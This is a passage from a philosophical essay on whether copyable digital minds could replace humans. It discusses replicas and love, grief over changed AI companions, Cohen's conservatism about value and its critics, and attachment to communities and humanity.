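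This is easier to accept for digital minds than for humans. A digital mind would presumably move to new hardware when its old hardware wore out, and each move would copy the mind and erase the original. If that ended a friendship, digital minds would lose their friends every time they changed hardware. Mara therefore has good reason to treat a single restored Paul as her friend.

If there are two replicas, each is related to Paul just as the single replica was. They cannot both be Paul, because they are two people. But it would be strange if Mara's reason to love one depended on the engineer never starting the other, so she seems to have reason to love both. She would have to divide her evenings between them. If she and Paul had been married, she would now have two husbands, and both would remember promising to be her only husband. Williams's claim that our idea of love would break down is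 plausible in this case.

### Whether the copy inherits the past

Milligan argues that a copy never gives a lover all the reasons for love that the original gave. His main example is Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*. Kelvin has spent ten years grieving for his wife, Rheya, who killed herself. On a space station above a planet, he meets a duplicate of her that the planet's ocean has created.

Some of Kelvin's reasons for loving his wife, Rheya, also apply to her duplicate, such as her gentleness and sense of humour. Others apply only to Rheya, who was there when he was weak or sad and came to love him through her own agency, whereas the duplicate loves him because the ocean made her that way. Kelvin also has reasons to love the duplicate that never applied to Rheya. The duplicate is unusually vulnerable, she shares his strange situation on the station, and he is a little like a parent to her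 because she came partly from his own desires and guilt.

Milligan even doubts that Kelvin can love the duplicate at first. Loving someone involves desires that depend on how that particular person is doing, and these take time to develop. Kelvin's desires are still tied to his dead wife, Rheya. The duplicate can love him immediately because she begins with Rheya's feelings. Milligan concludes that Parfit may be right that the newcomer ought to love Mary Smith's replica, but that this would be a new love, based on partly different reasons.

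The argument works better for *Solaris* than for a restored backup. Rheya's duplicate appears ten years after her death and is partly shaped by Kelvin's mind. Paul's backup records Paul himself, and its memory of the month he slowed down was formed during that month. If the replica is Paul, he was there. Saying that only the original was there assumes that the replica is someone else, which is the point in dispute. That assumption is reasonable while Paul is still running beside the replica, but not when the replica is all that remains of him.

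Even if two replicas both inherit Paul's past, Paul slowed himself down only once. If Mara owes him a month of computing in return, she owes one month in total, however many replicas there are.

### Making a person less scarce

Copying could also make people easier to reach. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm have asked whether digital duplicates, such as language models that closely imitate a particular individual, would make that person less valuable. A person is instrumentally scarce because she can pursue only a limited number of goals at once, and a duplicate could ease this limit. She is also intrinsically scarce because nobody else has her identity and experiences, and Danaher and Nyholm think a duplicate would not change that.

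Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value*, add the idea of relational scarcity. People have limited time, attention and emotional energy, which restricts the number, depth and quality of their relationships. Duplicates would relax the limit on the number of relationships. An influencer's duplicate could chat with far more followers than the influencer, and someone's duplicate could keep a lonely grandparent company between video calls.

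Voinea and colleagues do not expect duplicates to deepen relationships directly. They think that a relationship is valuable for its own sake only if both partners consciously experience it, and that a chatbot almost certainly experiences nothing. If a woman sends her duplicate to talk to her friend Eve, the woman herself takes no part in the conversation and may never learn what was said. The duplicate could help indirectly, by taking over routine conversations and leaving her more time for the people she values most. Easy access to duplicates might also make time with the real person seem more special.

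A conscious replica of Paul would be different, because he would experience his evening with Mara. If fifty Pauls were running, all of Paul's friends could see him every night. Each friendship might then seem worth less, since people value a friend's company partly because the friend could have been elsewhere.

Copying removes less scarcity than this suggests. Each Paul still has only one evening, and however he spends it, he gives up everything else he might have done. But the fifty Pauls would never have to choose between Mara and Paul's other friends. Mara could still tell that her Paul cared about her, but she would have fewer chances to see that he preferred her.

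### Chatbots that imitate the dead

Several companies already sell chatbots that imitate dead people, using material such as their messages, emails and social media posts. One promises customers that "you never have to say goodbye". *Can Chatbots Preserve Our Relationships with the Dead?*, a 2025 article, argues that a relationship with such a chatbot cannot continue the relationship with the person who died.

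The argument depends partly on the claim that a relationship continues only if the same two individuals are in it. In the film *Swan Song*, a dying man called Cameron secretly arranges for a clone with all his memories to take his place at home, and his wife, Poppy, notices nothing. The article changes the story so that doctors cure Cameron, who lives on in isolation. It seems clear that Poppy now has a new relationship with a different man without knowing it. Likewise, if someone secretly switched a woman's newborn for its identical twin, she would start a new relationship with the second baby and be separated from the first.

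The article then argues that the chatbot and the dead person are not the same individual. They share no body or brain. The chatbot also doesn't seem to share her beliefs and desires, because it predicts words from statistical patterns, which is poor evidence that it understands those words. Companies can even build it while she is alive, when the two are plainly distinct, and her death could hardly turn the chatbot into her.

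This is convincing about chatbots, and would be even if language models understood what they say, because a person's messages record only a small part of her mind. It is much less convincing about exact replicas. The change to *Swan Song* keeps Cameron alive, so the example supports a judgement about a copy that exists beside the original, but doesn't settle what Poppy should think if Cameron died and only the clone remained. A digital mind's backup would also preserve the beliefs and memories that a chatbot of the dead lacks.

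The article accepts that people's bonds with the dead can continue, and that a chatbot might help sustain those bonds, as visiting a grave does. A mourner can use a chatbot this way without believing it is the person she lost.

### What people lose when an AI companion changes

Users of AI companions already face questions like Mara's, because companies often change or withdraw the underlying models. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, then temporarily restored it for paying users after a backlash. The company announced that outside developers would lose access in February 2026. Users described the newer models as "cold" and "soulless".

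In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members. About 17% of the posts were about coping with model updates and loss. One member who lost access to GPT-4o for a week described the experience as crushing and said the day "she came back" was one of the five best of their life.

Zhang and Xie (2026) interviewed 25 people aged 21 to 34 for *The fragility of AI companionship*, most of whom described their relationship with a chatbot as romantic. Many had seen an update or fault turn their companion into a generic chatbot without its former personality, emotional tone or memory of their time together. One woman "downgraded" ChatGPT from romantic partner to friend after such a failure.

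A companion that keeps its memories does not always seem the same to its user. A participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) wondered after each update whether her companion was "still himself" or "just another AI model that had inherited these memories". A man in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) who tried to move his companion elsewhere called the result "a xerox of a Xerox". *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) examines disruptions in China. One user in that study found that a companion's manner had changed after a move to another platform, and said it "felt like losing my lover for a second time". But another rebuilt a companion in a new setting and felt that it had returned.

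Users who save a description of a companion's style and use it to rebuild him seem to treat him as a type, while those who ask whether he is still himself seem to treat him as a token. These reactions don't show whether people would accept an exact replica, because a persona that runs on a different model is only an approximate copy, and users may reject it just because it behaves differently.

The distress seems to go beyond annoyance at a worse product. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which users of the companion app Replika predicted how they would feel about losing various things. They expected to mourn their AI companion more than any other technology, and to mourn only a pet more, though they did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) summarises work by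 Do and colleagues on 30 disruptions to AI companions. Reddit users expressed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feelings immediately after these disruptions. In *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), intense grief tended to occur among people who saw their companions as strongly humanlike. People who thought a change was reversible got stuck trying to fix it, and those who ended the relationship themselves found more closure.

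These studies show that some people become attached to what they regard as one particular companion, and grieve when they think it has gone. They cannot show how common such attachments are, because the researchers looked where they were likely to find them. Nor do they show that the companion was conscious, or that an update harmed anyone besides the user, since a girl can grieve just as sincerely for a toy rabbit. Users are often unsure themselves, and one of Zhang and Xie's participants wondered whether she was talking to an intelligent being or to her own reflection.

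### Counting friendships between copies

If digital minds can be copied, a large population may contain fewer distinct friendships than its size suggests. Suppose engineers copy 100 digital minds until there are 10,000 of each, and every one of the million minds has 33 close friends. That makes 16.5 million close friendships. But if all copies of a mind are instances of one person, these friendships involve only 100 people, who can form at most 4,950 different pairs, or 5,050 if copies of the same person can befriend each other. Each distinct friendship would then occur more than 3,000 times on average.

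The question here is how many friendships there are to value, whereas Chappell's diversity principle gives similar things less value. A hedonist can ignore this question, since every copy's pleasure would count. It matters more to someone who thinks a friendship's value depends on particular people and what they have done together.

The lower figure is too low if the copies lead separate lives. Two replicas of Paul are different people as soon as both are running. Each can quarrel with his own Mara, make up with her and do her favours. After ten years, their friendships might have little in common except how they began. The lower figure is most accurate just after copying, or when an owner keeps restarting the same minds from the same saved state.

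Copying therefore cannot multiply friendships as quickly as it multiplies minds. Ten thousand copies of Mara and Paul would all remember ten years of friendship, but those years happened only once. To have many distinct friendships, the copies would need to live separately for a time, which would take as much computing as it would for minds with no shared past.

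## The case for keeping valuable things that already exist

Ada's parents have a reason to keep her because they love her. An official who could break up two strangers' friendship to make two equally good friendships possible doesn't have that kind of reason to leave it alone, but many people think she should. The Marxist political philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a reason that even she could have. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable.

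This view, conservatism about value, challenges premise 5 of the replacement argument because it gives everyone some reason to keep the many valuable friendships and communities in the human world. It applies only to things that have value, so it gives no support to an unjust law. It has little to do with party politics, and Cohen remained a socialist.

### Three reasons to keep something

Cohen describes three strands of conservatism. The main one concerns particular value, where people value something as the particular valuable thing it is and not merely for the value it contains. Someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one treats the first only as a container for beauty.

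The second strand is personal value, which a thing has because of its special relation to someone. Cohen was attached to an old pencil eraser that he did not think especially valuable. The third is acceptance of the given, the idea that people should accept some things as they are and not try to shape everything. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) quotes Cohen's remark that an attitude of mastery over everything is "repugnant, and, at the limit, insane".

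Suppose the official could also clear a village of 300 people, with a choir, a summer fair and families who have known each other for generations, and build a new village whose residents would be slightly happier and closer. The villagers have reasons of personal value to object. The official has never been there, so she has only the village's particular value to consider. Acceptance of the given would count against inspecting every village each year to see whether a better one would fit on the site, even if every village always passed. Similarly, if Ruth reviewed her friendship with Ben every January to see whether a better friend was available, she would be a poor friend even if she never replaced him.

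### The argument from cherishing

Cohen's main argument is about particular value:

1. Anything with intrinsic value, meaning value in itself and not because of its consequences, is worthy of being cherished.
2. If something is worthy of being cherished, people have reason to regret its destruction as such.
3. Someone who cares only about the value of things never has reason to regret the destruction of a valuable thing as such.
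4. So it is right to have a bias in favour of valuable things that already exist.

Premise 3 is close to true by definition. When a better statue replaces an existing one, someone who cares only about how much value exists sees a gain. She can regret the sculptor's grief, but not the loss of the statue itself.

Premise 2 depends on what it is to cherish something. Cohen points out that a person can decide to value a thing until something better comes along, but cannot in the same way decide to cherish it until then. *Cohen-Conservatism revisited* (2008) is a blog post about a workshop where Cohen discussed the idea. One commenter objects that people often give up cherished things for better ones, reluctantly and with great regret. This is true but consistent with premise 2, which requires only the regret. The blogger replies that giving something up also differs from passing it up. Someone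 might choose a well-paid job over one that would bring her more friends, yet be unwilling to give up a friend she already has for money.

Premise 1 is the weakest. The pleasure of a warm bath is good in itself, but nobody cherishes that particular sensation or minds swapping it for a better one. The premise is more plausible if it covers only things like people, friendships and works of art. A utilitarian can still deny that anything deserves to be cherished before somebody becomes attached to it. On that view, attachment makes lives better, but the official isn't overlooking anything if she doesn't feel attached.

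Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Quigley develops Scheffler's example of a painter, Jill, who cares about making particular paintings and not about the total amount of art in the world. She might destroy one painting to make another that she knows will be worse. Jill cares about paintings themselves, not just their value, but she has no bias towards the ones that already exist. So Cohen still has to explain why losing an existing thing matters more than failing to create a new one.

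### Where the reason to preserve comes from

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three versions of conservatism, which give different explanations of why we should preserve things.

Existential conservatism, a slight restatement of Cohen's view, is the claim that if an existing thing is valuable for its own sake, we have reason to preserve it, even when we could replace it with something of equal or greater value. On this view, the official has a reason to spare both the friendship and the village, whether or not she cares about either.

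Nebel objects that existential conservatism does not explain why we should regret losing the thing as well as its value. It also implies that we have reason to preserve every chalk drawing on a pavement and every pleasant sensation. Nebel finds it implausible, too, in cases where a loss could be reversed. Suppose All Souls, Cohen's old Oxford college, became a Christian rock record label, and we could reverse the change. Existential conservatism gives us a reason to keep the record label, provided it has some value, but no reason to bring back the college. Likewise, if the official had replaced the village with charming holiday homes last year, existential conservatism would favour keeping the holiday homes.

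Attitudinal conservatism, which comes from Scheffler, is the view that if we value something worth valuing, we have reason to preserve it, even when we could replace it with something of equal or greater value. Scheffler thinks that valuing something involves attachment, and that people can be attached only to things they are acquainted with. Ruth is attached to her friendship with Ben and cannot be attached to one that has not begun, so she has a reason to keep the friendship she has.

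Nebel thinks attitudinal conservatism covers too little. The official values neither the friendship nor the village, so she has only an indirect reason to spare them: their loss would harm the people who do value them. If the villagers would grieve, make new friends and end up slightly better off, even that reason would disappear, but Nebel thinks people should still prevent such losses if they easily can. The view also gives no reason to protect a wilderness that nobody has ever seen.

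Nebel prefers a third version, object-affecting conservatism. On this view, if a thing deserves our concern for its own sake and would benefit from surviving, that benefit is our reason to preserve it, even when we could replace it with something no less worth caring about. Nebel suggests that breaking a promise to a friend is bad for the friendship, and that ending the friendship is worse for it.

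This version explains why losing a thing differs from never creating it. Many philosophers think that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, and Nebel extends this to other things. Ruth and Ben's friendship would be worse off if it ended, but the two friendships the official could make possible lose nothing if they never begin. The official's reason to preserve the friendship does not depend on her own attachments. She also does not have to preserve sensations, because pleasure is good for people but has no good of its own that anyone should care about.

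Nebel's view protects relational goods only if friendships and villages have a good of their own, which Nebel is inclined to think but does not insist on. If only beings with feelings have a good, the official has a reason to care about Ruth, Ben and the villagers, but no reason to keep their friendship or village when they would be better off without it. If a friendship does have its own good, that good can conflict with the friends' interests. Suppose Ruth and Ben have drifted apart and would both be happier if they stopped meeting. It would be odd to tell them to keep meeting for the friendship's sake, so any reason to preserve a friendship for its own sake must be weak.

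### Whether history or existence matters

Consequentialists may be able to accept many of Cohen's judgements without accepting his view because, as Sass (2021) points out in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, they can count history as a source of final value. The pen that Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation may be more valuable for its own sake than an identical pen. A village whose fair began in 1780 may be more valuable than a new one with an equally enjoyable fair. Ruth and Ben's years together may make their friendship better than a new one that is otherwise just as good. In such cases, the supposedly better replacement isn't better, so a consequentialist can object to the exchange.

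This supports keeping humanity less than it seems to, because new things acquire histories too. A consequentialist comparing two futures has to count the history each will contain. A digital village running a thousand times faster than a human one would have a thousand years of experienced history after one calendar year.

Sass thinks that our reason to preserve a thing may also be stronger than our reason to create one like it. Suppose a town's reason to preserve an existing cathedral has a weight of 98, its reason to build a theme park 95, and its reason to build a new cathedral 90. If the town can have only one of the two, it should keep the cathedral if it already has one, and otherwise build the theme park. Sass adds that this judgement could hold even if a new cathedral would have acquired the same historical significance by the time the theme park opened. One explanation is that destroying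 the cathedral disrespects a heritage people already have, whereas failing to build one does not.

This argument would support keeping the village if its traditions connect people with their past. A private friendship usually doesn't connect anyone with a wider heritage, and Sass sets love aside because love gives different people different reasons.

O'Brien (2021), in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, argues that judgements about Cohen's own cases do not favour conservatism over standard theories of value, and offers another case that might. Quigley describes this case as a choice between two histories. In one, a valuable thing has always existed and ceases to exist at a certain moment. In the other, it begins to exist at that moment and lasts forever. The thing exists for equally long in both histories, but it is destroyed only in the first.

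If the thing is a village, many people would probably prefer the history in which it lasts forever. They might prefer it only because they hope to live alongside the village, so O'Brien stipulates that the person choosing would coexist with it for her whole life either way. O'Brien thinks that if someone who shares Cohen's attitude still prefers that history, this supports Cohen's view. Quigley accepts that people may have this intuition, but doubts that it is strong enough to explain why they resist replacement in everyday life. Quigley seems right. It is even harder to have a firm preference between a friendship that has always existed but ends tonight and one that begins tonight and never ends.

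That something already exists also seems to matter less when it is out of our reach. *Cohen-Conservatism revisited* reports a suggestion that people feel no pull to cherish things so distant that they could never affect us, and would not regret it if God replaced them with something better. But suppose a lake has lain under Antarctic ice for millennia, and we could irradiate its unknown organisms to produce more interesting ones. Doing so seems repugnant even though nobody was connected with the organisms before, perhaps because the connection begins when we act on them.

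### The charge of status quo bias

People also prefer what they have for bad reasons. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. They describe an experiment in which students randomly received either a mug or a large Swiss chocolate bar. When offered an exchange, about 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the students may simply have become fond of their gifts.

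That explanation is less likely to account for the results of a survey of electricity customers in California. About 60% of those with reliable service preferred their existing combination of reliability and price, and so did about 58% of those with much less reliable service. Only about 6% of each group chose the other group's combination.

Bostrom and Ord propose the reversal test to detect the bias. When someone thinks it would be bad to change a quantity in one direction, we ask whether changing it in the other direction would also be bad. If she says yes, she has to explain why the present amount is best. They apply the test to people who oppose raising human intelligence but would not want to lower it. It could also apply to someone who opposes a digital world with far more friendship. She would hardly want less friendship than there is now, and it would be a remarkable coincidence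 if the present amount were ideal.

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, replies that conservatism can supply the missing explanation. Reducing friendship would destroy existing friendships, and so would increasing it by replacing the friends. Either change would lose something valuable, so we have a reason to oppose both. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the reasons for change may be stronger. The argument also doesn't support opposing new digital friendships that would not displace existing ones.

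Nebel uses the example of Job, whose children die and who later receives ten more. Nebel argues that killing someone's children and giving him others does not improve matters. Cohen thought the reversal test did not apply to his view, because Bostrom and Ord restricted it to judgements about consequences. Nebel disagrees, because a world may be better in one respect when people do what they have reason to do, so Cohen's principle also affects how good the consequences are. Nebel therefore accepts that conservatism is a bias towards the status quo, but argues that this bias is sometimes rational.

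The reply is only as strong as the case for conservatism, which rests largely on intuitions about statues, colleges and loved ones. If those intuitions have the same cause as the electricity customers' answers, they are poor evidence. One way to check is to imagine that digital minds had always filled the world and somebody proposed to replace them with slightly happier humans. A conservative should object to this as firmly as to replacing humans. Someone who would welcome the humans may have good reasons other than conservatism.

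### What a time traveller could change

*Cohen-Conservatism revisited* also considers time travellers who change the past so that a thing we now cherish never exists and something better exists in its place. The blogger suspects that a conservative would not object. As the blogger recalls the workshop, Cohen thought that people have reason to be especially glad of how history turned out only when personal value is involved, as when parents are glad of their children.

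Suppose a time traveller could have persuaded the village's founders to choose a better site, where a happier village would have grown up. Today's villagers have reason to be glad that this did not happen. The official has no such reason, but she still has a reason not to clear the village now. Similarly, Ruth can be glad that she met Ben, but a stranger has no reason to prefer that past to one in which Ruth and Ben each found a closer friend. Regret over particular value is therefore a response to losing a valuable thing, not to its never having existed.

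The same applies to humanity. If better-off minds had lived on Earth from the start and humans had never evolved, an impartial conservative would have nothing to regret. A conservative can therefore accept premise 4, the claim that a world with more relational goods is better, and deny only that this settles what we should do once the less good world exists.

Whether a replacement is regrettable may also change once it has happened. In *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, Bader (2013) notes that if existing things have extra value, their replacements will have it too once they exist. Suppose the village is worth 100 units, plus 20% because it exists, and the new village would be worth 110. Beforehand, the official compares 120 with 110 and should refuse. Once the new village exists, it also gains 20%, and she should be glad that someone replaced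 a village worth 120 with one worth 132. Digital successors could likewise be right to celebrate a replacement that we would have been right to refuse, so their approval would not show that we should have gone ahead.

Bader concludes that treating existing things as having a status that people must respect would be more promising than giving them extra value. This approach avoids the changing totals but makes it harder to say when a large improvement justifies a loss.

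### How much better a replacement must be

Cohen allowed that some replacements are good enough to justify the loss. In Bader's formula, *y* should replace *x* only if

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*)

where *x* and *y* are the values of the two things, and Δ(*x*) is the extra weight that *x* has because it exists. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes, and partly disagrees with, Cohen's warning that readers should not expect him to say how much weight conservatism deserves against other considerations.

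Quigley suggests modelling the bias as a multiplier. A moderate conservative might treat a familiar thing as 1.2 times as valuable as it is, while someone who multiplied by 3 would be an extreme and indefensible conservative. In Hong's example of beneficent replacement, ten digital minds with a combined 10,000 units of well-being replace a human who has 10. Quigley's multipliers would raise the human's 10 units to 12 or 30, but blocking the replacement would take a multiplier of at least 1,000.

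A living woman has a right not to be killed, so her protection doesn't depend on this calculation. Villages and friendships don't have such rights, and a modest bias towards keeping them is realistic. Sass accepts that a historic building should usually make way for a hospital that people badly need. That bias would stop us from replacing a village with one that is 10% better, but it wouldn't stop us from replacing it with the enormously better communities that digital minds might have.

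A multiplier also gives strange results when improvements come in steps. Suppose we could replace the village with one that is 10% better, then replace that one with another 10% better, and so on. After 25 replacements, the village would be almost eleven times as good as the original. With a multiplier of 1.2, we should refuse every step but agree to replace the original directly with the final version.

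The idea that existing things deserve a multiplier on their value is even less convincing for love. *Against Conservatism About Value*, a blog reply to Cohen, mentions a button that would replace someone's children or spouse with slightly better ones. If the multiplier were the only reason not to press it, we should press it happily once the new family was good enough.

Quigley explains the bias differently, in a way that is compatible with maximising value. People become attached to familiar things and suffer when they lose them, and a person who always looked for improvements would probably be miserable. We can count these harms among the consequences, but a large enough gain would still outweigh them. The explanation could even support successionism. Quigley thinks that someone who has spent years designing a dream home is attached to it and so has a reason to build it, even though it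 has never existed. Someone who has spent years imagining a digital civilisation might have a similar reason to create it.

### Replacement one generation at a time

Conservatism applies more clearly to protecting living people and their present bonds than to protecting humans not yet born. It also applies to digital minds once they exist. If an owner wanted to erase the digital minds Ines and Otto to run a newer edition, a conservative would have reason to keep them and their friendship, even if the new minds would be better friends.

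Humans would lose the advantage of being there first if digital communities already existed too. Suppose there were two villages, one human and one digital, and only enough energy to keep one. A conservative would give both extra weight because they already exist, but if that weight was proportional to their value, he or she would still favor the more valuable village.

Shiller's gradual replacement is the hardest case for conservatism because it doesn't require anyone to destroy anything. Ruth and Ben stay friends until one of them dies, as they would have anyway. On Nebel's object-affecting view, humans who are never born lose nothing, so we have no reason to create them for their own sake. Digital minds that are never built also lose nothing, so the view gives no reason to carry out the replacement either.

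Cohen's bias covers future things that will exist whatever we do, as well as things that exist now. Bader infers that if something and its replacement would both exist whatever we did, the bias covers both equally, so we have no reason to regret losing the first. But gradual replacement involves choosing successors, since a place in the village could go to a human child or a digital mind. Bader argues that when something will certainly disappear and we decide which of two things follows it, the bias concerns only whether something fills the place, not which thing does. If so, a conservative has no reason to prefer the child.

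Communities have a stronger claim than unborn individuals, because they already exist and can outlast their members. If a village of 300 people has no newcomers and each generation is half the size of the one before, the fifth generation after the original will have about nine members. Its choir will probably have stopped singing long before then. People's choices will have ended something valuable, even though nobody cleared the village. Cohen's conservatism can require us to preserve valuable things as well as not to destroy them, so it gives the villagers a reason to prevent this.

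But digital minds could fill the empty places. They might learn the local songs, argue about the fair and look after the last human villagers. After five generations, the village might have no human members, but it has replaced all its members many times before, and its traditions could be as strong as ever. A conservative who thinks something valuable has been lost would have to say what. It could be humanity itself, if humanity is valuable in its own right, but it would not be the village. The human friendships there would have ended as they always had, when one of the friends died.

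## Attachment to humanity and to particular communities

If digital minds joined a village one at a time, its choir and fair could survive the death of its last human member. Whether someone who loved the village should mourn depends on what she loved about it. Love for a particular person gives no one a reason to want new people to exist, so it does little to prevent Shiller's gradual replacement. Love for a village, a church or humanity might do more, because these last only if new members keep arriving.

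### How a community differs from a friendship

Community is a relational good, since nobody can belong to a community alone, but it differs from friendship in more than scale. A friendship ends when one of the friends dies, and nobody else can take that friend's place. A community consists of its members, the practices they share and a history that outlasts any of them. A village choir might have sung the same carols for two hundred years, although no singer stayed for more than sixty.

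Membership doesn't require closeness either. A newcomer can belong to the choir before she has made a friend there, and a longtime member can be loyal to it while disliking many of the other singers. Part of what members get from belonging is a place in something that began before them and will go on without them, which even a very good friend can't give them.

People who love a community therefore have a reason to find successors for its members. Ruth has no reason to want somebody to replace Ben. But if she loves the choir, she has a reason to want it to have altos in 2100, even though she can't love those altos and needn't care who they are. This reason covers people not yet born, but successionists can ask why the altos have to be human.

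### Scheffler's four reasons

Samuel Scheffler applies a similar thought to humanity as a whole in *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018). Utilitarians say we should care about future people because their well-being matters as much as ours. Scheffler thinks this makes our concern sound too much like duty and sympathy, and he offers four other kinds of reason.

Reasons of interest arise because the worth of many of our activities depends partly on humanity surviving long after we die. Reasons of love arise because many people love humanity, and its destruction would distress them as harm to a loved person would. Reasons of valuation concern other things we value, such as singing, jokes, friendship and family celebrations, which would disappear with humanity. Reasons of reciprocity arise because future people depend on us and some of the value of our lives depends on them.

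Digital successors could satisfy most of these reasons, and only love clearly depends on who the successors are. They could finish our mathematics, sing, tell jokes and have friends, and we and they could depend on each other as Scheffler describes.

Hilary Greaves, reviewing the book, doubts that Scheffler has found an alternative to the utilitarian account. She objects that reasons of love and valuation mostly describe our concern for the future without justifying it. Someone who asks why we should worry about future generations can just as well ask why we should love humanity. She also finds it somewhat grotesque to protect quadrillions of future people in order to feel better about one's own everyday life. Scheffler denies that he means this, and says that we have an interest in future people's survival partly because they matter to us. Greaves replies that reasons of interest then add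 nothing to the other reasons. In her view, we love humanity because we recognise that future people matter, as utilitarians have always said. She adds that utilitarians can think a flourishing future would be much better without thinking we have a duty to bring it about, and that they can recognise motives other than sympathy.

If Greaves is right, love of humanity should transfer to digital minds whose lives would go better. But attachment to particular people doesn't seem to need justification, and love of humanity could be equally basic. Greaves's objection still applies to anyone trying to persuade people who don't feel this love, because telling them that others feel it gives them no reason to share it.

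### What people love when they love humanity

Wallace develops Scheffler's idea in the journal *Inquiry*, arguing that we love humanity not just as a biological species but as one that has sustained a complex set of cultural and personal meanings over its history. People who love humanity in this sense will care whether there are future generations, but their love does not give them reasons to care directly about what happens to individual future people. Ruth's concern for the choir has the same structure.

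In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Frick compares two reasons for wanting humanity to last. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. The other, which he defends, is that humanity has final value and that sustaining it is the right response. If trillions of people could live either all at once before dying out, or one generation after another over a much longer time, someone who only counts happy lives would have no reason to prefer the longer history. Frick would, because people can cherish and protect a thing without wanting more instances of it. If he is right, a trillion digital minds would not provide more of what makes humanity valuable, however happy they were.

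Frick also imagines human generations that each start from scratch, knowing nothing of those before them. The species survives, but he thinks "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost".

In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns asks what Frick means by the word. If he means individual humans, his argument doesn't rule out extinction, since we could cherish the humans we have and create no more. The Great Sphinx can last for millennia without new sphinxes, but humanity is like a forest, which disappears unless new trees grow. If he means the capacities he admires, such as language, moral reasoning and a sense of history, other beings could have them. Some philosophers welcome this result. Finneron-Burns quotes Toby Ord, who would count any new kind of moral agent we gave rise to as part of humanity, and Nick Bostrom, who defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life.

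Finneron-Burns proposes that humanity consists of human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. The choice of definition decides whether humanity survives in each of these futures:

| Future | The species *Homo sapiens* | Reason, culture and flourishing in any body | A species with a cultural history (Wallace) | Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing (Finneron-Burns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
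| Human generations that know nothing of each other | Yes | Probably | Mostly lost | Probably |
| Humans who have lost the ability to reason | Yes | No | No | No |
| Digital minds brought up in human traditions | No | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Digital minds with no human traditions | No | Yes | No | No |

Finneron-Burns has to explain why bodies matter. She suggests that even if it makes no difference from a cosmic perspective who writes music, it may matter to us that humans do. She concludes that it would be no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. This goes too far, because although humanity as she defines it would have ended either way, a planet of friends who still sang our songs would surely be better than an empty one.

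### Digital children in human traditions

Some AIs might be some of us. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli considers what theories of our nature imply about this. Animalists hold that each of us is a human organism. They might widen "us" to include species that descend from ours and keep our culture, but they would still exclude anything non-biological. On the psychological approach, we are minds, each held together over time by things like memory, intentions and character. Digital minds might then be some of us if the right mental states depend only on how a system functions, but not if those states require living tissue.

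Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about human extinction would reject animalism's implications. If the environment deteriorated so badly that people could survive only by gradually replacing everything except their brains with artificial parts, an animalist would have to call this extinction. But Sauchelli doubts that digital systems could have the kind of consciousness that characterises us, and so that they could be some of us.

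These theories are about what kind of thing a being is, which doesn't settle whether it belongs to a community. Most humans have never belonged to the village, though they are the same kind of thing as the villagers. Suppose a couple there bring up a digital child, Nell, who learns the carols from an old tenor in the village choir and later teaches them to others. She has a better claim to carry on the choir than a human who has never heard of it. Similarly, an adopted daughter can inherit her family's recipes and feuds without sharing its genes.

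Engineers who started a million ready-made minds on a distant server would not be continuing the village in this way, however happy the minds were. They could give the minds recordings of the carols, but nobody in the village would have taught the minds or known them. Attachment to communities therefore counts against the fast copying that makes digital minds so efficient, but much less against a slow succession in which humans raise digital children, who raise others in turn.

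Traditions may still change when bodies do. Wallace notes that nearly all meaningful human activities depend on the limits of our biological nature, and that changing those limits too much might take away the activities' value. His clearest example is athletic competition. Carols also have pauses because singers need to breathe, which Nell might not need to do. She could choose to sing as if she did, as a chess player chooses not to consult a computer, but a tradition might feel different if its members had to pretend to have the needs that shaped it.

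### Loyalty to one's own kind

The most direct defence of humanity is that it is ours. Bernard Williams's essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006) starts by claiming that there is no cosmic point of view from which human beings could be important or unimportant. People who favour humans need only think that humans matter more to us, not that they matter most to the universe. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking about their mental abilities.

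Peter Singer, Williams's main opponent, thinks we should look instead at characteristics such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams replies that those have no cosmic importance either. If any product of evolution is spectacular, he says, it is the variety of insects. We value reason and culture, but we also value human beings, and he doesn't see why only the first preference should count.

Many of Williams's opponents appeal to an impartial observer who takes everyone's experiences into account. Williams thinks anyone who took on all the world's suffering would find it unendurable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu answer that the observer would take happiness into account too. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams, suggesting the happiness would be little consolation to anyone who felt so much pain. Singer and Savulescu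 have the better argument. A doctor can decide which patient needs help first without feeling either patient's pain, and we can likewise compare two futures without living through both.

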